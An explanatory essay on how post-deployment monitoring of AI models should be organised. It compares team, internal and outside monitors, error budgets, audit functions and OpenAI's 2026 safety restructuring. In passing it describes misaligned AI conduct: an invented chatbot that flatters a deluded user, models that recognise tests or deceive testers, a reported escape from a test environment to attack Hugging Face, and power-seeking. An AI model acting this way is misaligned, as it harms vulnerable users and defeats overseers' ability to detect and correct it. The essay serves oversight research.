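# Should model monitoring report outside the team that shipped the model?

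## What monitoring a deployed model involves and who it can report to

Model monitoring means watching a released AI model while people use it, to find harmful or unexpected behaviour. Monitors read logs and complaints, run automated classifiers (programs that flag certain kinds of conversation) and review samples of conversations. Companies also test their models before release, but they do so under controlled conditions. The same model can also answer the same question differently at different times, and some models can tell when they are being tested. For these reasons, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls monitoring after release a necessary complement to testing before it.

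One classification has six kinds of monitoring, ranging from whether the service is running to whether it benefits people on a large scale. Who receives the report matters little if a server is down. It matters a good deal if a recent release is hurting people, because the shipping team, the group that built and released the model, will take the blame.

Regulators have asked for monitoring in general terms. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) lists the main instruments, including NIST's risk framework and the EU AI Act, which requires monitoring and serious-incident reporting for high-risk systems. A duty to monitor does not by itself determine whom the monitors report to. They could report to the shipping team, to someone else in the company, or to no one in the company, and the choice may affect whether anyone acts on a warning.

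### One warning, five steps

In an invented case, a company releases an update to its chatbot. In training, the engineers rewarded replies that users had rated highly, and users rate agreement highly, so the new version agrees more than the old one. One user believes that his neighbours can hear his thoughts. The old version used to suggest that he see a doctor, but the new one tells him that he has noticed something real and helps him plan how to confront the neighbours.

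Someone first has to notice the problem. The user won't complain, because he is delighted with the chatbot. So are thousands of others, and the satisfaction figures go up. A participant in the NIST workshops remarked that pop-up surveys tend to get answers only from unhappy people, so they would probably miss these users, who are harmed but happy. The company's self-harm classifier doesn't flag his chats, since he never mentions self-harm. The warning comes from his sister, who fills in a support form. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) divides information about a released model into which applications contain it, how people use those applications, and what harm results. Different people hold each kind of information. The company has the chat logs, while the neighbours know about the harm and may never have used the chatbot.

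An analyst reads the form, pulls forty conversations that look similar, and has to interpret them. Some turn out to be fiction, and in others the old version would have replied in much the same way. She needs a baseline from before the update to tell a fault from ordinary noise, and it helps a lot to know that the engineers changed the reward. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how to set such baselines and wanted agreed thresholds for when a deviation should trigger a review.

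Then she has to pass the warning to her manager. She writes that the update reinforces users' delusions, but her manager, who has eleven other items for the weekly meeting, shortens this to a concern about tone. Forty conversations out of several million also look insignificant on a slide. For this kind of reason, *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a proposal for outside monitoring, proposes escalating findings by severity, so that one grave incident counts for more than many trivial ones.

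Someone at the company then decides whether to withdraw the update, restrict it, patch it, or leave it alone and keep watching. That person may have promised the update to the board. Monitors may have stop authority, which is the right to pause, restrict or withdraw a model without the shipping team's consent.

The last step is follow-up, in which engineers withdraw the update and someone checks that the chatbot has stopped agreeing, keeps the conversations as evidence, tells the people affected, and writes a test to catch the same fault next time. Companies can easily neglect this step. One workshop participant told NIST that it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly. Some of this work now happens in public. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, describes how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misalignment (roughly,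 model behaviour that departs from what the developers intended). It came with six reports on behaviour from the preceding six months.

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* has a similar sequence: observe, detect harm, preserve evidence, notify, alter or withdraw. It leaves out the middle of the story above, in which an analyst has to persuade her own company. The reporting line probably matters most at that stage.

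A warning is ignored when someone sees a sign of trouble but it has no effect, because nobody passes it on, nobody understands it, or somebody overrules it. If the sister had never written and no analyst had looked, there would have been a fault but no ignored warning, and the first remedy would be better instruments. When a warning is ignored, the remedy depends on why. An analyst who takes all forty conversations for fiction lacks knowledge. A manager who softens her memo may understand it fully but want to protect a bonus. An executive who reads the memo and keeps the update has used a power that somebody had to hold, and may be right, since monitors also raise false alarms, which are hard to tell from true ones except in hindsight. If the executive orders a withdrawal and nobody carries it out, the warning has in effect been overruled by neglect.

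### What a reporting line consists of

A reporting line consists of several powers: to appoint the monitors, set their pay, fund their work, see their findings first, and dismiss them. Different people can hold these powers, even though an organisation chart shows only one line.

Suppose the chatbot company moves its analyst under a chief risk officer, who hires her, sets her salary and alone can dismiss her. The head of the shipping team still pays for her computing out of the product budget, and receives each of her reports two days early to correct errors of fact. She is independent on the organization chart, but the shipping team can cut the funding for her computing, and it has two days to persuade her to change a finding before anyone else knows about it.

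Outsiders can rarely see arrangements at this level of detail. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares what leading AI developers publish about their reporting channels, their monitoring of users and outputs, and their routes for escalation and whistleblowing, but warns that published policies do not show the full range of internal practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' published plans for managing severe risks. Amazon's plan got 25% for incident escalation because it mentions that protocols exist, and 0% for an executive risk officer because it mentions none, though Amazon may still have one.

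Monitoring has three basic designs, which differ in who does it. In team monitoring, the monitors belong to the shipping team and answer to its head. In separate internal monitoring, they work for the company but answer to someone outside the shipping team, such as a risk chief or the board. In outside monitoring, they are evaluators, auditors or regulators whom the company does not employ.

Monitors outside the team that shipped the model vary in how independent they are of the company. A government inspector does not depend on it, but an evaluator whose contract the company can decline to renew depends on it for appointment, funding and dismissal. *The Watchtower Imperative* insists on financial as well as organisational independence, arguing that evaluators who depend on a company's money reproduce its internal conflicts of interest. In *Position*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop want governments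 to collect and connect the monitoring data. Stein and Dunlop had earlier asked only that companies make a senior member of staff, with a support team, accountable for risks after release. Either of the internal designs could satisfy that request. However, a participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures.

Companies can also mix the designs. A monitor might sit with the shipping team and attend its meetings while her pay and job depend on the risk chief. The shipping team might run the daily monitoring while a separate unit rereads a sample of the same conversations. A company might also let an outsider work on its premises with staff-like access. Companies call this person an "embedded evaluator", a misleading name because it sounds like team monitoring even though the evaluator works for someone else.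 Findings might also go to several places at once. *The Watchtower Imperative* would send them to the company deploying the model, the regulator of its sector and national cybersecurity bodies.

Whatever the mixture, running the monitors is a separate job from checking that the monitoring works. The chatbot company's analyst is running the monitors when she reads flagged conversations. To check the monitoring, someone could write fifty conversations in the voice of a deluded user, feed them into the system, and count how many reach the person who can withdraw the update. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, draws the same distinction in a framework for its examiners. The framework lists "oversight" (who monitors an AI system and who is accountable for its use) separately from "assurance" (evidence that the controls keep working) (OCC, 2026).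 Internal audit, a company unit that tests whether other controls work and reports to the board, often does this kind of checking. A company could therefore let the shipping team run the monitors and move only the checking elsewhere.

### Effective challenge

Banks met this problem before AI companies did. They use statistical models to approve loans, value assets and estimate losses, and a bank has little reason to look for model errors that increase its profits. In April 2011, two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the OCC, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, generally known as SR 11-7. Its guiding principle was effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the model changed.

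The regulators tied effective challenge to incentive, competence and influence. They wrote that reviewers have a stronger incentive to find fault when the review is more separate from the model's development, and when pay and company culture reward criticism. Competence means the technical skill to analyse a model critically, and for formal validators it also includes familiarity with the business that uses the model. Influence gets findings acted on, and comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and the support of senior managers.

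They also described how challenge goes wrong when it comes from people who benefit from the model. Users of a model are less likely to question an output that favours them, and may conclude from a run of good results that the risk is low. The chatbot company's rising satisfaction figures would be an example of such results.

SR 11-7 did not require a separate department. Separate reporting lines can support independence, the regulators wrote, but a bank should judge independence "by actions and outcomes". Developers could do some of the checking themselves, so long as an independent party reviewed it critically and did further checks. To assess reviewers' influence, the regulators suggested looking for actual cases in which a bank had changed a model, or its use, because of a review. This is a much better test than a job title, and it works as well for a chatbot as for a credit-scoring model.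 The guidance applied to models in use as well as new ones, and ongoing monitoring was one of its three core elements of validation.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance rewords the principle of effective challenge but keeps it, saying that reviewers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. The definition no longer includes incentives, though the agencies still mention misaligned incentives between development and validation groups as a conflict of interest. They also put even less emphasis on organisational structure than before, and now hold that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, rather than on how the bank structures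 its risk function.

Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from the new guidance. A footnote excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) as too novel and fast-changing. For national banks, the OCC's examiner framework covers these systems. The agency announced the framework on 4 November 2026 in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a title that follows the US government's current term for AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new requirements.

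Effective challenge applies to AI companies only by analogy. Regulators wrote it for banks, and even inside a bank the current guidance would not cover a chatbot. It is still worth borrowing because it breaks the vague question of whether a monitor is independent into incentive, competence and influence, which we can examine separately using evidence.

The three designs should differ on these requirements. Team monitoring should probably do well on competence and badly on incentive, and outside monitoring should do the opposite if someone other than the company pays for it. Separate internal monitoring should fall somewhere between, and its influence should depend heavily on whom it reports to. These are only expectations. Evidence from other fields is easiest to use when sorted by the same requirements, because a study of who pays an inspector bears on incentive but may not bear on influence.

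### A calculation with invented figures

Each requirement matters most at particular steps. Competence governs noticing and interpreting, incentive governs passing up, and influence governs the decision and the follow-up. (Only roughly: a monitor with poor incentives may never build the classifier that would have noticed.) Because the steps form a chain, the chance that a fault leads to completed action is the product of the chances at each step, each taken on the condition that the warning got that far:

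P(action) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

All the figures in this table are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Step | Team monitoring | Separate internal monitoring | Outside monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Interpreted correctly | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Passed up | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Decision to act | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Followed up | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| **All five** | **18%** | **25%** | **10%** |

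The outside monitor is the best of the three at passing warnings up, but it performs worst overall because it misses or misreads most faults before it can issue a warning. Team monitoring ranks second overall, although it has the highest figure at three of the five steps.

None of this ranks the real designs. If the outside monitor had a desk in the building, and its chances of noticing and of interpreting correctly both rose to 0.75, its total would be 19%. If it also had stop authority, and this raised the chance of a decision to act to 0.90, the total would be 34%, the highest here. If the monitors instead stayed in the shipping team but had a protected channel to the board, and this raised the chance of a warning being passed up from 0.50 to 0.85, team monitoring would reach 31%. Because the chances multiply, fixing the weakest step helps most. Raising a 0.5 to certainty doubles the total,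 while raising a 0.9 to certainty adds only a ninth.

The condition attached to each chance matters. Suppose there are two steps, and that half of all faults are obvious, with a 0.9 chance of passing each step, while half are subtle, with a 0.1 chance. Averaged over all faults, the chance at each step is 0.5, which suggests that a quarter of faults lead to action. The true figure is 41%, and almost all of those are obvious faults. Only 1 in 100 subtle faults leads to action. A company could report a respectable overall rate and still miss nearly every fault like the one in the chatbot.

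The formula also doesn't account for false alarms or delay. A company that withdrew every update would score 100%, and a correct decision in March about a January update would score the same as one made in January, despite two months of harm.

A company can use both designs. If team monitoring and outside monitoring ran side by side with the figures in the table, and failed independently, at least one would lead to action in 26% of cases, which is better than either alone. They would be unlikely to fail independently if both sets of warnings went to the same executive.

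## The case for monitoring by the team that built the model

In the invented table, team monitoring lost most of its warnings in the middle steps, where one person has to pass the warning up and another has to decide what to do. People who favour this design would argue that those steps arise from the distance between the person who sees a fault and the person who can act on it. An engineer who can reverse the release herself doesn't have to write a memo that a manager might shorten. If every warning were certain to be passed up, team monitoring would total 36%, more than any other arrangement in the table.

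They would add that builders recognise trouble sooner. The analyst in the chatbot case had to find out that the engineers had changed the reward, which anyone on the shipping team would already have known. A team that runs what it made also learns from it, since the person woken at night by a fault can often prevent the next one.

One argument for monitoring by the team that built the model is that central reviewers arrive late, when the launch date is fixed and they can only approve the model or start a disruptive dispute. Their reports may not change much either. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes the worry that a central function can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them, and that the staff writing those warnings are not the closest to the models. According to TNW, many security organisations have moved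 such analysis into engineering teams for this reason. The article gives no figures on whether the move helped, so the argument is plausible but not yet established.

### Running what you built

Suppose the chatbot company adopts team monitoring. Engineers on the shipping team take turns carrying a pager. The update goes first to 1% of users, in what engineers call a canary release. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company keeps its services running, describes recurring arguments over the size and length of the canary between people who want to ship and people who want to wait.

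The engineer on duty watches a dashboard that compares the two versions' failed requests, refusals, classifier flags and complaints hour by hour. This gives her the baseline that the analyst lacked, because both versions serve the same sort of people at the same time. If the new version looks worse, she sends its users back to the old one, which is still running. Rollback also works after a full release, as when OpenAI withdrew an over-agreeable update to GPT-4o within days in 2025.

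Afterwards the team writes a postmortem, an account of what failed and why. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a template written for an imaginary game service, requires one after any sufficiently large incident, with at least one top-priority task to fix the root cause. According to the template, changes to the software cause roughly 70% of outages. If that is close to typical, it makes sense for whoever made the latest change to investigate first.

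*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the on-call system that OpenAI now has for the training and testing of its stronger models. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word) and send anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams together. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This default is clever because a tired engineer who can't decide has to stop the run. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

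Rare faults are hard to catch with a canary release, though. If the update makes the model feed a user's delusion in one conversation out of 100,000, and the company handles ten million conversations a day, a canary that receives 1% of them will produce about one such conversation a day.

### The error budget

The engineer's team also wants the launch to succeed, which creates a conflict of interest. Google's error budget is the best answer that supporters of team monitoring can give to this problem.

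Google judges its product developers largely on how fast they ship. It judges its site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep the services running, on how rarely those services fail. Left alone, the two groups settle each launch by bargaining, and the result may only show who negotiates better. So they agree on a number beforehand. Product managers set a target for how reliable the service should be, and an automated monitoring system measures how reliable it actually is. The budget is the amount of failure that the target permits:

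error budget = 1 − target

Developers can release while any of the budget remains, but once it runs out, launches stop until the service is back within its target.

A target of 99.9% uptime over 30 days allows 43.2 minutes of downtime (0.1% of 30 × 24 × 60 = 43,200 minutes), the same figure that a Google talk gives in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*. If one bad release takes the service down for 30 minutes on 3 May and another takes it down for 25 minutes on 20 May, the total of 55 minutes exceeds the allowance by about 12 minutes, so launches stop. They resume on 2 June, when the first outage drops out of the 30-day window. Google Cloud (2018) recommends a rolling window like this one over a calendar month, in which exceeding the allowance on day 1 stops launches for weeks, but exceeding it on day 28 stops them for only a few days.

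Google counts failed requests instead of minutes of downtime for a worldwide service, because some part of the service is nearly always up. With a 99.9% availability target, a service that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them.

When people agree on the number matters more than the exact number. They set the target when nobody has a launch to protect, so nobody has to argue in launch week that this launch is the dangerous one. The team also becomes what Google describes as "self-policing". When the error budget runs low, developers ask for more testing themselves, because another outage would block their next release.

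It adds, in brackets, an important condition: this only works if the SREs have the authority to stop launches. The developers decide from day to day how to spend the budget, but people with a different incentive can stop launches, so Google's arrangement is a mixture of team monitoring and something more separate. Thurgood's template exempts urgent repairs and security fixes from the freeze, and sends disputes about the calculation to the chief technology officer. Google also lets a team that has trouble launching loosen its target. This can be sensible, since someone on an unreliable phone can't tell 99.99% from 99.999%, but a team under pressure will probably judge it sensible too often.

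### A budget for harmful replies

Could the chatbot company set a similar budget for harmful replies? Suppose that it handles 300 million conversations in 30 days and decides that at most one in 100,000 may encourage a delusion. Its budget is then 3,000 conversations. (These figures, and the ones that follow for this company, are invented.)

The company would have trouble counting bad conversations because, unlike failed requests, they don't leave an error code in the log. A conversation that feeds a delusion looks like one with a satisfied customer. A good classifier might catch 60% of the bad conversations and wrongly flag one harmless conversation in 10,000. In a month with exactly the budgeted 3,000 bad conversations, it would flag 1,800 of them and about 30,000 harmless ones, so the raw count would be more than ten times the budget.

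Reading a random sample doesn't help much. If the company's target is one bad conversation in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 would contain no bad ones 90% of the time at the target rate and 74% of the time at three times that rate. To be 95% sure that the rate was below the target, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 conversations and find no bad ones.

The company could have people read everything the classifier flags, about 1,060 conversations a day, and then correct for the ones it misses. But that correction relies on the 60% figure, which may no longer hold after the next update. If the new version encourages delusions in gentler language that the classifier doesn't recognise, the company will record less harm even as the actual amount rises.

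Scripted tests are easier to count. Each day the team could send the live model 2,000 messages written in the voice of a deluded user. If the old version went along with 20 of them, the team could agree to roll back any version that goes along with more than 40, since a jump that large would almost never happen by chance. With a rule like this, the team would probably have caught the update in the chatbot case within a day. The rule covers only faults someone has thought of, and it works less well on a model that can distinguish tests from real use.

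The harms are not interchangeable either. Google makes a similar distinction in ordinary software. If a contacts application sometimes fails to show profile pictures, engineers fix it promptly, but if it shows one user's private contacts to another, Google thinks it appropriate to take the whole service down. No number of missing pictures would be as serious as that. A company could give each kind of harmful reply a weight, but it would then have to write down how many mild ones equal one that helps a user confront his neighbours, and most companies would not want that document to appear in court.

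One of Google's methods for setting a reliability target is to estimate how much more the service would earn if it were more reliable. For a service with $1 million in revenue, going from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900, so the company should pay for the improvement if it costs less than that. For the man who believes that his neighbours can hear his thoughts, the same calculation may show that fixing the model would lose money, because he likes the new version and renews his subscription. Product managers have a commercial reason to set a strict target for outages, because outages annoy customers, but they have much less reason to set one when the people harmed are happy.

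A launch freeze also leaves the current version running. That is tolerable if an outage is already over, but a chatbot that encourages delusions will keep doing so during the freeze, so the rule would have to require a rollback.

A budget therefore looks workable for faults that a company can name in advance, count easily, and accept up to a set number. For the gravest faults, a fixed limit that triggers a stop the first time it is exceeded makes more sense.

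### OpenAI moves safety into research

OpenAI is the main current example of a company moving its safety staff closer to the people who build the models. Most of the work involved is testing before release, so the example is more relevant to reporting lines than to monitoring a model in use.

OpenAI had already dissolved several dedicated teams. It announced Superalignment, a team for controlling future AI systems smarter than people, in July 2023 and disbanded it in May 2024. It disbanded AGI Readiness in October 2024. In early 2026 it moved the seven members of a third team to other jobs, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

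In July 2026 OpenAI reorganised its remaining safety teams. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo obtained by Wired's Maxwell Zeff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Chen explained that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often. He also told Wired that safety staff should be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches, which is in line with the argument that central reviewers arrive late.

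The next change is in dispute. The Financial Times reported in August that, at the end of July, OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, and divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which retells that report, quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as wanting "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". An OpenAI spokesperson then told journalists, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the report and said it understood that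 the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when TNW updated its own article on 18 August.

In both accounts, separate people are in charge of separate risks. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team, which matters if a danger spans two areas or someone has to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. TNW objected that nobody outside knew who would now make that declaration. The denial partly answers this by naming Jain. Under the July arrangement, though, Jain reports to Glaese, who is responsible for both research and safety.

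### Grading one's own work

TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that critics of the July change say a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. More generally, a team that monitors its own model is judging its own work, and the company rewards it for growth. This pressure exists at OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to cut "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. The standard warning from outside the industry is Wells Fargo, where risk staff answered to the business whose sales practices they were supposed to check.

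Two people who resigned from OpenAI have made related complaints. Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment, left in May 2024 saying that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 launches, left in the autumn of 2026. His essay in The Atlantic argues that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson was alarmed by the same short release cycles that Chen saw as a reason to bring safety and research together.

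Defenders of team monitoring can fairly reply that Leike's team was a dedicated one, and it struggled. OpenAI had publicly promised Superalignment 20% of its computing power, but the team never received that share, according to people familiar with its work who spoke to Fortune (2024). Like the analyst whose computing came out of the product budget, the team was less independent than the organisation chart suggested. Robinson's complaint doesn't clearly favour either design. Robinson thinks the problem is cultural and that new rules alone won't fix it, and wants AI companies to have layered safeguards like those at nuclear plants and busy airports. That is a reason not to rely on the shipping team alone, but the team could still be one of the layers.

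Their other reply is the error budget, or any other stopping rule fixed in advance. I think this is the stronger reply in principle, but it works only if the people who want to launch can't change the rule. A company could require that any looser target wait until the next quarter and have the consent of someone outside the shipping team. That would fix most of the problem, though the team would no longer be monitoring its model entirely on its own.

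Working close to the model doesn't guarantee that a warning reaches the people who need it, either. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) recounts that an internal team had seen early signs in late May, but the significance of those signs did not reach the leaders handling the response.

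### The August 2026 slowdown

A few weeks after the reorganisation, OpenAI held back its next model, Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release, and said its largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and reported that OpenAI judged the safeguards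 good enough for release.

OpenAI's response is some evidence in favour of this arrangement. The company had just put safety under a head of research, yet it accepted what it called great cost and delay, with a share sale coming and competitors close behind. It also acted on a rule made in advance, since its framework, first published in December 2023, had committed it to pause development at the Critical threshold (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI acted when it could not exclude the danger, more than three weeks before confirming it. An error budget is supposed to produce this sort of behaviour.

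However, it is weak evidence for the new reporting line, because OpenAI might have slowed down that month under any structure. The framework predated the July reorganisation, and much of the testing presumably did too. The Hugging Face attack had also just happened. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, but its September account says the company paused training for two weeks afterwards to harden its systems.

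The restart was also OpenAI's own decision, based on evidence it gathered and judged itself. Written rules leave much of this to a company's judgment. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that same month that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. The two companies had different models, so both could be right.

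OpenAI delayed Astra before it had any customers, which is easier than withdrawing a product that people use and like. It did so because it found that the model was extremely good at something, and a team may report that more readily than it would report that last month's release has been hurting people. OpenAI also hasn't said who made the decision in August. It could have been Jain, Glaese, Altman or a committee, and only some of those would count as the team stopping itself.

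## The case for a separate monitoring function inside the company

If someone outside the shipping team has to guard the stopping rule, the closest option is another employee of the same company. People who favour separate internal monitoring want monitors to keep an employee's access without depending on the people they judge. At the chatbot company, the analyst would keep her login and her place at the launch meeting. She would also still know the engineers, one of whom might mention over lunch that the team had changed the reward. But she would answer to a chief risk officer or to the board, so the head of the shipping team could no longer cut her budget or write her appraisal.

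The argument is that a monitor inside the company can have access to the conversation logs without depending on the team that shipped the model. She needs to see the logs to do her job, but the head of product doesn't need to set her pay. An outsider would need a contract to read the same logs, and the company could refuse to sign it.

Whether a separate monitoring function works depends on details such as who can dismiss the monitor and who hears from her first. Internal auditors have had a long time to work these out, and their professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), dates from 1941.

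### An auditor with two bosses

Under the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), a company's board approves the audit unit's mandate (its authority, role and responsibilities) and the charter that records it. The IIA released the Standards on 9 January 2024, and they took effect a year later, according to Grant Thornton's *New Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024).

The board also has most of the powers that make up a reporting line. In a separate paper on how companies should divide up their risk work, the IIA says the board should hire and fire the head of internal audit, approve the audit plan and provide the resources for it. The head of audit reports mainly to the board and can meet it without managers present. She may also report to a senior executive on administrative matters, such as approval of her leave and travel costs. The previous edition of the standards called this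 a "dual-reporting relationship", and *Standards Update Mapping new to old* matches that passage to Principles 2 and 7 of the current edition.

Auditors send their findings to managers as well as to the board, so managers can fix problems quickly but can also dispute the findings early. Pay could also undermine this arrangement. If the executive who approves an auditor's leave also decides her bonus, he has power over her that the board may never notice.

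The standards are rules for auditors, and the IIA can't force a board to accept them. When a board or its executives reject one of the conditions, the head of audit has to explain, with examples, what the unit would lose, and discuss alternatives. If they still disagree, she can conclude that her unit doesn't conform to the standards, write down why, and make the record available to the outside assessors who review the unit's quality. This sanction is mild, but the board might find the record awkward to explain later.

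The IIA's definition of a board is a bigger weakness, because it can mean the head of the organisation where there is no board or similar body. At a small start-up, the auditor might therefore report to the founder whose decisions she is checking.

### Where monitoring fits in the Three Lines Model

Many companies use the Three Lines Model, set out in a paper by the IIA, to assign responsibilities for managing risk. The IIA (2020) announced the current version in July 2020 and dropped "of Defense" from the name. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) writes that the model is common in finance and spread quickly after the crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2021 survey that Schuett cites, 88% of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland said their organisation had adopted it.

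The first line provides the product and manages the risks that come with it. The second line gives expert help with those risks, monitors how the first line handles them, and challenges its decisions. A chief risk officer usually heads the second line. The third line is internal audit, which examines everyone else's work. The IIA intends these as roles rather than departments, and one person may have both first-line and second-line duties.

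At the chatbot company, the shipping team is the first line, and the analyst who reads flagged conversations for the chief risk officer is in the second. An auditor in the third line might write the fifty conversations in the voice of a deluded user and follow them through the system. Suppose, using invented figures, that the classifier flags 42, analysts recognise 36 of those as delusions, and 8 reach the executive who can withdraw the update. The auditor can then tell the board that the classifier and the analysts work fairly well, and that most of the missing conversations are lost when a manager summarises their work. Without this information, the board would probably pay for a better classifier.

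Auditors shouldn't also run the monitors, because they would be checking their own work. The IIA tells auditors not to give assurance on anything they are, or recently were, responsible for. It also keeps them out of management decisions, so internal audit is a poor place for the power to stop a release. An auditor who had withdrawn an update would later have to judge whether that was the right decision. The power has to belong to the chief risk officer, another executive or the board.

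That leaves the monitors in the less independent of the two units. The IIA warns that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines", because their advice and challenges are part of how managers make decisions. The IIA does allow the chief risk officer to have a direct line to the board, which some financial regulators require. That helps, but the chief risk officer still takes part in managing the company, unlike the head of audit.

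Schuett applies the model to AI companies. The first line runs from the leaders of individual research projects up to the executive in charge of research or product development, and the second line is mainly risk, legal and compliance staff. Schuett advises against giving second-line duties to the technical safety, ethics or policy teams, which rarely see risk management as their job. That advice is awkward for monitoring because the people best able to interpret a strange conversation often work on those teams. OpenAI does the opposite and pages its safety, security and research staff together for its most serious alerts.

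Nobody has shown that the Three Lines Model as a whole reduces risk. Schuett found no high-quality study of the question, only studies of internal audit on its own, and suggests that companies implement the model so differently that researchers struggle to compare them.

### Schuett's case for internal audit at AI companies

A year later, Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) made a longer argument for the third line. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what the executives tell them. The chief risk officer can tell them how large a risk is, and the head of audit can tell them how far to trust that estimate. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, some directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information. Schuett uses the episode to show how much can depend on a gap between what executives and directors know, without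 claiming that an audit unit would have changed the outcome.

Auditors could also find safety practices that seem sound but don't work. A company's tests of its own model can mislead it. The company may never test for some dangerous ability, and laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The people who run the tests often built the model and want to release it, so they may play down a worrying result without quite realising it. Behavioural tests also can't show why the model behaved well, which would matter if a model learned to deceive its testers. An auditor could question how the company chooses its tests, sit in when staff discuss the results, and challenge convenient interpretations of them.

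Several companies have committed to pause development or deployment of a model if their safeguards are too weak for its abilities. A pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate. Schuett wants auditors to attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether the company is keeping its commitment or only going through the formal steps.

The last benefit Schuett lists, and the one most relevant to ignored warnings, is that internal audit could be a place for worried employees to go. In Schuett's example, an engineer sees early signs that a model is seeking power, and the head of the research project threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The auditor can take the matter to the board without the information leaving the company. The chatbot company's analyst, whose manager turned her memo about delusions into a concern about tone,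 would be able to take the original memo to internal audit.

Schuett admits that audit slows things down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of the methods, which might have delayed the release by more weeks or months. But rushed releases can be expensive too. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This only partly answers the concern about delay, because investors could see Bard's mistakes but would not see a chatbot quietly encouraging delusions in users who like it.

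Another limit is that senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, and audit units everywhere constantly struggle to stay independent. The last is that the unit is only as good as its members, and few people know both auditing and AI. Schuett concludes that companies need outside auditors too, and that governments may eventually have to require internal audit. All of this is argument rather than evidence, because at the time, as far as Schuett could tell, no leading AI developer had an internal audit unit to study.

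### How an audit unit could work

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) covers what to audit, who should do it, how often, and what the auditors may see.

An audit can examine the model itself, the systems around it, or how the company makes decisions. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it costs the most, and the findings go out of date quickly as people discover new ways around the model's safeguards. Auditing decision-making is cheap and its findings last longer, but it can miss technical problems. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies but had failed to patch known weaknesses.

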